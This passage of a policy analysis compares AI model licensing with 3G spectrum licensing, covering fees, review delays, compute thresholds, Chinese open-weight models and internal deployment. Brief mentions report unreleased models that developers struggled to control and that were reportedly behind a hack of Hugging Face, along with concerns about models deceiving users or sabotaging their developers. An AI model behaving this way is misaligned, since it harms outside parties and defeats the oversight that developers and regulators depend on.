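### Scarcity and exclusive rights

Spectrum is scarce because transmitters interfere with each other, whereas permission to release an AI model doesn't use up anything another developer needs. In Gruber's model of the mobile industry, a government that releases more spectrum makes room for more operators, but an AI regulator has nothing comparable to release.

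The scarce resource in AI is computing. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the hourly rent for Blackwell, an advanced Nvidia chip, doubled between February and May 2026. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model on rented chips pay that rent whether or not the law requires a licence. If the number of AI licences were not capped, permission would not be scarce, so there would be no bidding war like the one for Britain's 3G licences in 2000. This weakens the comparison between AI and 3G.

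Operators paid so much for 3G licences partly because the licences were exclusive. An AI licence would only lift a ban that the same law imposed, and competitors could get one too. A developer would therefore pay much less for it, but would also lose less by avoiding it. A government could make the licence more attractive, for example by buying AI services only from companies that held one.

### Whom the licence protects

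A spectrum licence mainly protects its holder. If a pirate station drowns out a mobile operator, the operator's customers complain and the operator asks the regulator to act. An AI licence, by contrast, is meant to protect everyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes requiring developers to show that their most advanced systems are suitable for release, and letting auditors prohibit any release that poses a significant unresolved risk to the American public. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testing but not a licence, and its aim is similarly broad. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and serious damage to civil liberties or competition.

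Most of these harms would fall on people who had never used the model. Someone who sets up a router in a crowded band suffers from the crowding and may decide to pay for something better, but someone who switches to an untested AI model may notice nothing wrong and so have no reason to switch back. This supports the warning. It also makes switching to untested models more serious than choosing Wi-Fi over 3G, which cost an operator some revenue but put nobody in danger. Licensed developers would at least have a commercial reason to report competitors that ignored the rules.

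### Copying, borders and withdrawal

People who transmit in the same place on an unlicensed band have to share its capacity, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete copy. Users still need chips to run the model, which limits heavy use but not how many people can have it. Of the six differences, this one probably does the most to make the warning more plausible for AI than it was for 3G.

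Borders also contain AI less well than they contain radio. A Londoner who disliked British 3G prices in 2003 couldn't use a cheaper network in Spain, because its signal didn't reach London. The same person can now get an answer from a model on a foreign server within seconds. A government can still make it harder for foreign services to take payments or sign contracts with local businesses. Borders inside a country are easier to deal with. The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating would override state AI laws, Stan reports, so an American developer couldn't get easier terms by moving to another state.

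A regulator can withdraw a spectrum licence and order the operator to switch off its masts. It can do much the same to a model that runs only on the developer's machines. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, relies on developers being able to withdraw a model. It would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. This isn't a licence, because the NSA couldn't veto the release. A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Otherwise it would owe at least $100,000 a day.

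Withdrawal no longer works once a developer has published the weights. The daily fine applies to a model "controlled by that person", so a court might have to decide whether anyone controls a model that thousands of people have downloaded. One developer who published weights without the required check could permanently weaken the licence for that level of capability.

### A worked example of fees and delay

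In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user can give a task to either a licensed model or an open-weight one. The licensed model's answer is worth 12 cents to the user and costs 8 cents to produce. The open-weight model's answer is worth 7 cents and costs 4 cents. The user picks the model with the larger difference between value and cost.

| Case | Value of licensed answer | Price of licensed answer | Gain from licensed model | Gain from open-weight model | User picks |
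|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or delay | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Licensed |
| One-off fee, price unchanged | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Licensed |
| Usage fee of 2 cents, passed on | 12 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Open-weight |
| Delay from a review | 10.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 3 | Open-weight |

The one-off fee has no effect because it is a sunk cost, whereas the usage fee makes every task more expensive to serve.

The review delay matters even if the licence is free, because the user has to use an older model, whose answers are worth less, while the regulator examines the new one. The user prefers the licensed model by only 1 cent, so neither a fee of 0.6 cents nor a delay that lowers the value of its answers by 0.5 cents would make them switch, but the two together would.

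The usage-fee result assumes that developers pass on the whole 2 cents. Suppose serving a task costs a developer 5 cents, so it earns 3 cents at a price of 8. If it raised the price to 8.9 cents after the fee, the user would gain 3.1 cents and stay, and the developer would still earn 1.9 cents. Developers with comfortable profit margins would probably absorb part of the fee to keep their customers, but a developer whose price barely covered its costs couldn't.

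Users also differ in how strongly they prefer the licensed model. If 1,000 users preferred it by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, a 2-cent fee would lead about 200 of them to switch. Those 200 would be the people who gained least from the better model, perhaps because they used it to tidy up emails, and a safety regulator has little reason to worry about them. Someone planning a cyberattack may already prefer an open-weight model because nobody monitors it, whatever the licensed one costs.

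The example leaves out habit, privacy and the trouble of switching, and it assumes the open-weight model does not improve. If that model improved until its answers were worth 8.5 cents, the user would gain 4.5 cents from it and switch even with no fee or delay. An observer who saw the switch soon after a licensing law took effect might wrongly blame the law.

### How many developers a fee leaves room for

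A one-off fee can still change the market by keeping developers out. Suppose *n* developers compete over the life of one generation of models, and each earns 12/*n*² billion dollars before its fixed costs. A single developer would earn $12 billion. Two would earn $3 billion each, less than half as much, because competition lowers prices as well as dividing the customers. Each developer has to spend $0.5 billion to build its model.

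Four developers would earn $0.75 billion each, enough to cover their costs of $0.5 billion each. A fifth would bring earnings down to $0.48 billion each, so it stays out. A fee of up to $0.25 billion per developer would leave room for all four. With a fee of $0.5 billion, each developer would need to earn $1 billion, so only three could stay, earning $1.33 billion each. Gruber's model of mobile operators gives the same kind of result.

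If one developer leaves the market, that can also drive users away from licensed models. The industry's total earnings rise from $3 billion with four developers to $4 billion with three, and part of the increase would probably come from higher prices. If the price in the earlier example rose from 8 cents to 9.2, the user's gain from the licensed model would fall to 2.8 cents and the user would choose the open-weight model. A one-off fee therefore leaves prices unchanged only if it doesn't change the number of competitors.

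The effect of the fee also depends on when the government announces it. If the announcement comes after all four developers have built their models, each compares earnings of $0.75 billion with a fee of $0.5 billion and stays. Whether all four build the next model depends on whether the fee applies to the company or to the model. If each company pays only once, they all will. If every model needs a new payment, the next one costs $1 billion in total and one developer drops out. Unlike the price of a 3G licence, a fee on each model would recur, so developers would take it into account each time they decided whether to build.

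These figures are based on identical developers and a fixed market. If demand grew until each developer earned 27/*n*² billion dollars, the market could support five even with the fee. Investors who expect later profits may also fund a developer that is losing money, and a large technology company can pay for AI with money from its other businesses. Competition from open-weight models would have the opposite effect by limiting how far the remaining developers could raise prices. The example shows that a fee can remove a competitor, but it is less useful for predicting how large the fee would have to be.

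### The charge, the review and the threshold

A government that wants to charge for AI without making users switch models could charge for both licensed and open-weight models. Suppose it taxed computing at 20% and collected the money from cloud companies. If the prices in the example consist entirely of computing costs, the licensed answer would cost 9.6 cents and the open-weight answer 4.8. The user would gain 2.4 cents from the first and 2.2 from the second, and so would stay with the licensed model. With the same 1.6-cent fee on the licensed model alone, the user would have switched to the open-weight one. The tax would miss people who ran models on their own machines or rented chips abroad.

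A tax on training would not raise the cost of running the trained model on each task. Sammet and Wale proposed such a tax at an AI governance hackathon to slow progress towards the most general systems. The tax would equal a model's number of parameters times the amount of training data times a set rate, with an exemption for anything below a threshold. In their illustration, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text is $1 billion. At the same rate, the tax on a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would be $10 million.

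The proposal favours a tax that rises in proportion to a model's size over one that rises steeply near the size at which models become dangerous, because nobody knows exactly what that size is. If someone built an equally dangerous model with half the parameters, a proportional tax would fall by half, but a steep one might almost disappear. The proposal concedes that companies with existing models would have an advantage, since the government couldn't tax those models retroactively. A commenter objected to the comparison with carbon taxes because they suit a problem with many polluters who each do harm in proportion to what they emit, while in AI a single training run could do most of the harm.

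High fees may also make a regulator more lenient. Italy and France both awarded 3G licences for 15 years and later extended them to 20. An AI developer that had paid a large fee might ask for easier safety conditions in return, so a safety regulator is probably better off charging only what its tests cost.

The length of the review may matter more than the fee. Suppose the value of the licensed answer falls by half a cent for every month that users wait for a new model. The 21-day review in Warner's bill would reduce it by about 0.35 cents, and the user would stay. A 90-day review would reduce it by 1.5 cents, enough to cause the switch shown in the table. A mobile operator had to wait for permission only once in twenty years, whereas an AI developer would have to wait with each new model. If a developer has a new model ready every six months, a 90-day review would leave its customers with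 the previous model for about half the time, compared with about 12% for a 21-day review.

A government could avoid the wait by not requiring approval. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that a draft House bill of June 2026 relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. Under that design, an audit that finds a model dangerous can't by itself keep it off the market. A firm deadline is a compromise, but a regulator that runs out of time must either approve a model it hasn't finished testing or refuse one that may be safe.

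The threshold determines how good a model can be without a licence. In the example, the best exempt model gives answers worth 7 cents. If a lower threshold left only models whose answers were worth 5 cents, the user would gain 1 cent from an exempt model and stay with the licensed one even after a 2-cent fee. But a lower threshold would bring more developers, many of them small, under the licensing rules, and it would not affect a foreign developer that ignored the law and kept offering the better model.

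Bills also differ in how they decide which models to cover. Hawley and Blumenthal's applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which a developer can estimate before starting. The July version of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives uses the same figure but also counts later modifications. A company that took a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it would exceed the threshold. Warner's bill instead covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition would include a small but dangerous model. The developer might not know that the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and the bill lets it contest the need to register. The Future of Life Institute would combine training compute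 with other criteria.

### Paul Milgrom's market for computing

Paul Milgrom, a Stanford economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for his work on auctions, is closely associated with the design of spectrum auctions. His company is now developing a market for AI computing. This is a private market rather than a permit scheme, since people who control chips sell time on them to people who need it.

The market proposed in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) is meant to make offers easier to compare, since an AI company usually has to ask each cloud provider for a price. The company's needs may also be flexible. It might want Nvidia's newer B200 chips but accept more hours on the older H100 if they cost a little less, or it might let someone with an urgent job interrupt its work. In a combinatorial auction, buyers can bid on whole packages and list the alternatives they would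 accept. A computer then finds the combination of bids that creates the most value.

In 2025 Milgrom's company, Auctionomics, and OneChronos, which runs electronic exchanges, announced that they would start with forward contracts, in which a buyer and a seller agree now on the price of computing to be delivered later. AI companies have so far tried to secure supplies and prices through long-term purchase agreements, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026). Two large exchange groups, CME and Intercontinental Exchange, have announced plans for futures based on the price of renting chips. CME had hoped to start in early October 2026 but didn't have regulatory approval in time, Campbell reports in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. At the end of that month the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts in the United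 States, was still considering its approach, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). The commission's decision concerns how people may trade on the price of computing and has no bearing on whether a model is safe to train.

In a spectrum auction, the government creates a right to transmit and sells it. In Milgrom's market, where developers rent chips, the government sells nothing and sets no limit on the total, and a high price encourages companies to build more data centres. A high price for compute permits, however, would not lead the government to issue more. A developer might need both to rent chips and to buy a permit to train on them. If the government halved the number of permits, their price would rise, while chip rents would probably fall unless the owners found other uses for the chips.

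A private market could still affect how well a licence worked. Salmon expects every buyer to become a potential reseller, which would help small developers that can't negotiate long contracts with a cloud company. Resale could also make large training runs harder to trace. If one company reserved 10,000 chips and resold the time to another, the cloud company's records might list only the first, unless the regulator required the exchange to report who ended up using the chips.

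## Whether AI use and development move to less governed channels

American companies adopted Chinese open-weight models on a large scale before any federal law required developers to get a licence to release a model. Such a law therefore can't have caused the shift, and other explanations have to be considered first.

### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the trend. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Both chairmen are Republicans who regard Chinese AI as a security threat, so they had little reason to exaggerate the models' strengths.

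The committees looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

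Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures miss much of this use, as would a fee on the sale of AI services. The use is still partly governed, because Airbnb has to obey American consumer and privacy law. There is no official check on the model before anyone downloads it, but American law did not require one for closed models either.

The Commerce Department's demand that Anthropic get export licences can't have started the trend, because it came in June 2026, after the committees had written to Airbnb and Anysphere about Chinese AI in April. Fear of future rules is harder to dismiss as a cause. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that it discouraged American developers from publishing weights, which would have left companies like Airbnb with fewer American models to download. Yet Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, while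 Congress was considering several bills that could block such a release.

Open models' growing capability fits the timing better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. By August 2026 two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March.

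Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has similar evidence from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In August, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably move to cheap models sooner than most developers. Mozilla also surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Many of them use an open model in addition to a closed one, much as people with mobile contracts also use Wi-Fi at home.

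Part of the low price comes from Chinese policy. The committees report that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. A fee on American models would widen the existing price gap. However, the supply of Chinese models may not last. The terms of some new ones require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Copies that companies had already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

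DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company that can switch so easily would probably respond quickly to a fee on closed models or to a better American open model.

### How far behind the open models are

The appeal of open models depends on how much a user gives up by choosing one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this in days, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.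 The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap has not closed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. An open model published tomorrow could plausibly be two to six months behind.

A lead of that size is shorter than some proposed reviews. Fable 5.1 reached the public around 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. If American closed models had each needed a 90-day review, Fable 5.1 would have come out around 30 November, and for nearly four weeks the most capable model available to the public would have been a Chinese one that anyone could download. A 21-day review would have left Fable 5.1 six weeks ahead.

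This calculation assumes that Moonshot would have finished on the same day regardless, but it might not have. The committees cite federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of their abilities. A developer that learns from its rivals' public models has to wait for their release, so a review that delays the leader might also slow its followers.

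The average gap can also hide differences between tasks. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. It says this matters mainly for work that would take a person eight to twelve hours, because both open and closed models can do shorter tasks and neither can reliably do longer ones. On cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The committees were more alarmed, citing an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, GLM's maker, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had, five months earlier, judged too dangerous for general release.

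The two estimates differ by only a month or two, and even the longer lag gives defenders little time. The committees say that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from the Zhipu model. For a regulator worried about attacks, the existence of such a model matters more than how many law-abiding companies use it for customer service.

### Blocked services, delayed products and departures

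In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Some people also appear to have kept using blocked services.

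In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky later examined more than 36,000 programmers and found less dramatic effects. Inexperienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Both papers measure programmers' work, not how many of them moved to another AI service. A four-week block is also much harsher than a licence, which would leave approved products on sale.

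The same authority issued an order against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. The order could stop DeepSeek from handling Italians' data, but anyone could still download and run the model's weights.

Several companies delayed products in the European Union in response to regulation. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed EU competition rules. These delays, which came from privacy and competition law, gave Europeans a reason to look elsewhere, but the obvious alternatives, such as ChatGPT, were also subject to EU privacy law.

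Meta's response runs against the warning from 3G, because regulation, or uncertainty about it, led an open-weight developer to supply less to Europe. In 2024 the company decided not to offer Europeans its open-weight models that could interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The terms for Llama 3.2 then withheld the right to use those models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there.

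Companies that have threatened to leave over AI regulation are easier to find than companies that have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened several offices in the EU.

The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, did move its headquarters, from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the decision to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on sales of advanced chips. Manus relied on other companies' models, so its move is weak evidence of how easily a frontier developer could relocate. The company was also trying to get closer to American money and technology, not to escape a licence. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal, so the company still faced Chinese scrutiny after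 moving.

### Models that stay inside the company

The least visible option for a developer is to use a model without releasing it. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

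The debate is about danger rather than licences, but it shows that a developer can gain a lot from a model it never sells. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Internal use can also harm outsiders. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models.

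Patel (2026) explains in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* why the gap between internal and public models may grow even without new laws. A company that releases a model has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All this takes effort away from building the next model. Patel argues that if AI increasingly does the research, the leading company may expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model.

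A licence required only for release would make selling a model more expensive without adding to the cost of internal use. For example, a model might bring in $500 million a month for six months, until a successor replaced it. The company estimates that preparing the model for customers would cost it $2 billion by delaying the successor. Releasing the model immediately would therefore earn a net $1 billion. A three-month review would leave only three months of sales, worth $1.5 billion, so the company would do better to keep the model to itself. It could still use the model for research throughout. Requiring the same review before internal use would remove this advantage of internal use.

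Most companies can't ignore sales for long, because they need revenue to pay for computing. A rival's release can also force a developer to respond. These pressures should keep much of the frontier on the market, but they are weakest for a company with plenty of money and a long lead.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated from a chart that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by about 5 points on average on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. This gap arose without a federal release licence, so it is a rough baseline for judging any future law.

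Outsiders can learn only as much about internal models as the developer allows. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR had unusually good access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

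Regulators often have weaker powers over internal models than over public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A company's own use can count, but research is exempt and the boundary is unclear. |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must file quarterly summaries of internal use and report incidents within 15 days. |
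| New York's RAISE Act | The duties are similar, with registration and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill | Enforcement applies only when a developer releases a system outside the company. |

The last of these is the closest to the problem. Regulators could ask any covered developer for its code or weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. Users, journalists and independent researchers often find faults in public models that the developers missed, but internal models don't get this outside scrutiny. Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems.

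Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that developers would use the most advanced systems first inside their own companies. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as public releases.

Patel proposes to reverse the incentive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to offer the model to the public during that time. A company that kept a model private could then not use it to help build the next one.

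Patel reasons that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its own successor. This is persuasive if the fear is that the model will deceive its users, but less so if the fear is that customers will misuse an obedient model, because a few hundred vetted employees are less likely than millions of strangers to ask it for a weapon. Patel answers that if a developer's monitors can't catch such a request, the developer can't trust them to catch sabotage in its own data centre either. Even so, the rule could push a company to release a model before its defences against misuse are ready.

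### Training thresholds

Whether developers would deliberately stay below a threshold is easier to study in hardware than in models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that reduced the rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800. Nvidia had made the change because it had a large market to protect and could comply by lowering one number.

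An AI developer has less freedom, because halving the computing for a training run normally produces a worse model, and a company competing at the frontier would lose customers. The incentive to cut computing is strongest when a planned run is just above the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could cut it by a tenth and lose little, but one planning a run ten times as large would have to give up most of the model's advantage.

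The more serious problem is that a developer can fall below a threshold without trying. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, and its published figures for V3 can be used to estimate roughly how much computation the training took. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a thirtieth of the American bills' 10²⁶. The extra training that produced R1 was small by comparison, so a licensing rule based on either threshold alone would have exempted R1, even though the model startled American politicians.

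In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that such thresholds rest on the assumption that models improve mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. That used to be true, and more computing produced a better model fairly predictably, so regulators could estimate a model's abilities from the size of the run. By early 2025, returns from larger pretraining runs seemed to be falling, and developers were getting better results from models that spent longer reasoning before they answered. That reasoning takes place after training, so the computing it uses doesn't count toward the training total.

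Caputo described a possible change. Some of the computing has since moved to another stage of training rather than out of training altogether. Mills calls reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, a primary training method. It can require a lot of computing, which a well-drafted law would count. Caputo thought the EU's phrase about the computing used for training might have to be read very broadly to cover the newer methods. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do read it broadly, and include computing used to generate artificial training data.

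Training compute is therefore still useful for finding the largest developers, but unreliable for deciding which models are safe enough to exempt. The EU partly allows for this. It presumes that the stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities.

### China's filing rules

China has the closest thing to an AI licence in regular operation. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Although this is formally a filing, in practice a company can't open a covered chatbot to the public until officials accept it. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March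 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August.

A government standards committee described the tests in guidelines issued in February 2024. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Most of the risks concern what the model might say, including political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. The regime mainly checks speech, and would give an American safety regulator little idea of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

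The filing requirement has not kept many services off the market. China's internet regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Applications that only called a model that had already been filed could use a lighter registration with local officials. This makes the rules easier for small companies, but it also encourages them to build on approved models instead of training their own.

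The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, use it internally or sell it only abroad without filing. Publishing weights on a foreign website may not count as a public service in mainland China either. But the 2024 guidelines told anyone building a public service on another company's foundation model to choose one that had been filed. An openly released model could therefore reach foreign users freely while its use in Chinese consumer products remained controlled.

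China introduced something like a licence, left open weights largely outside it, and became the leading source of open-weight models. This pattern fits the warning, but avoiding the filing process can't be the main reason Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights, because they also run public chatbots in China, which need a filing. Alibaba released the first Qwen weights in early August 2023, shortly before the Measures took effect, although the government had published a draft in April.

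Government encouragement is a better-supported explanation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, China's State Council has explicitly called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. Open release also brings developers foreign users who might never have trusted a chatbot hosted in China. The filing rules may have made open release slightly more attractive, but the government was also promoting it. A Western government that licensed AI while discouraging open weights might get quite a different result.

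### Reasons to stay with licensed suppliers

A three-month lead matters most to customers who need the best model available. Mozilla finds that the leading closed models are still markedly better at professional work such as expert analysis, and at finding scattered facts in very long documents. A bank that uses AI to check contracts may lose more from one missed clause than it would save in a year by switching to an open model. Such a customer would probably tolerate a fee, but a long delay would be more of a problem because it would remove the lead the customer was paying for.

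Many buyers also want a supplier they can hold responsible. Mozilla promotes open technology, but reports that open models reach products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. It blames a shortage of tools for running open models. Closed models usually come with security certificates and the paperwork hospitals need for handling patients' records, whereas a company that downloads an open model has to arrange these itself. About a quarter of the developers surveyed named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. A government licence could also reassure buyers, and companies might pay extra for it.

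That preference has limits. Developers who had given up open models complained mainly about the work of operating them, and they were no more likely than continuing users to cite compliance as a concern. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert who expects companies and utilities to put lower upfront costs ahead of safety. The committees evidently share some of that doubt, since they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure instead of trusting buyers to avoid them.

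The need for chips also limits movement to less governed channels. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its worldwide sample of AI supercomputers and China 15%. A developer can't easily move a frontier training run to a country with few large data centres. This concentration is less of an obstacle to using a finished model, but heavy use still needs a lot of hardware. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the top of its index, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below.

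Many users of open models rent them from hosting companies such as Fireworks and OpenRouter. These companies have offices, bank accounts and business customers, so a government could require them to check the models they offer. The amount of open-weight use is therefore a poor measure of how much activity regulators can't reach, because much of it passes through companies they could easily find.

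### Evidence that a licence caused the movement

If open models gained customers after a licence took effect in 2027, the first explanation to consider would be that the trends of 2026 had continued. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group of users who faced the same models and prices but not the licence. If a usage fee were charged only to American customers, customers in other countries could be that group. For example, if open models' share of AI use rose from 30% to 42% among American companies and from 30% to 39% among similar Canadian ones, the fee might explain about 3 of the 12 percentage points. Researchers would also have to check that the share had been changing at the same pace in both groups before the fee.

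The effects of delays would be easier to study if their length varied by chance. A regulator might examine one model in 30 days and a similar one in 120 because the second arrived during a backlog. If the second developer's customers left for open models at a higher rate, the wait would be a likely cause. Companies such as DoorDash keep records of the models they evaluate, and these could show whether a customer left because of price, delay, a better rival or some combination.

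If developers shrink training runs to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the distribution of run sizes should show it. Before the law, runs just below the threshold should be about as common as runs just above it. An unusual cluster just below it afterwards, with few runs just above, would suggest avoidance. The best evidence of relocation would be where a company trained its next model, because moving its headquarters may change little else. Investigators would also want to know whether the company still sought permission to sell to American customers.

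Measuring internal use requires information that only developers have. A regulator could ask them when most of their employees gained access to each model and compare that date with the date of public release. If the interval grew after a release licence took effect, and grew more for models that needed the licence than for those that didn't, the law would probably be responsible. Regulators would have to start collecting these dates before the licence took effect. They would also have to include models that were never released, since a company that responded to the law by keeping its best model private would otherwise be missing from the figures.
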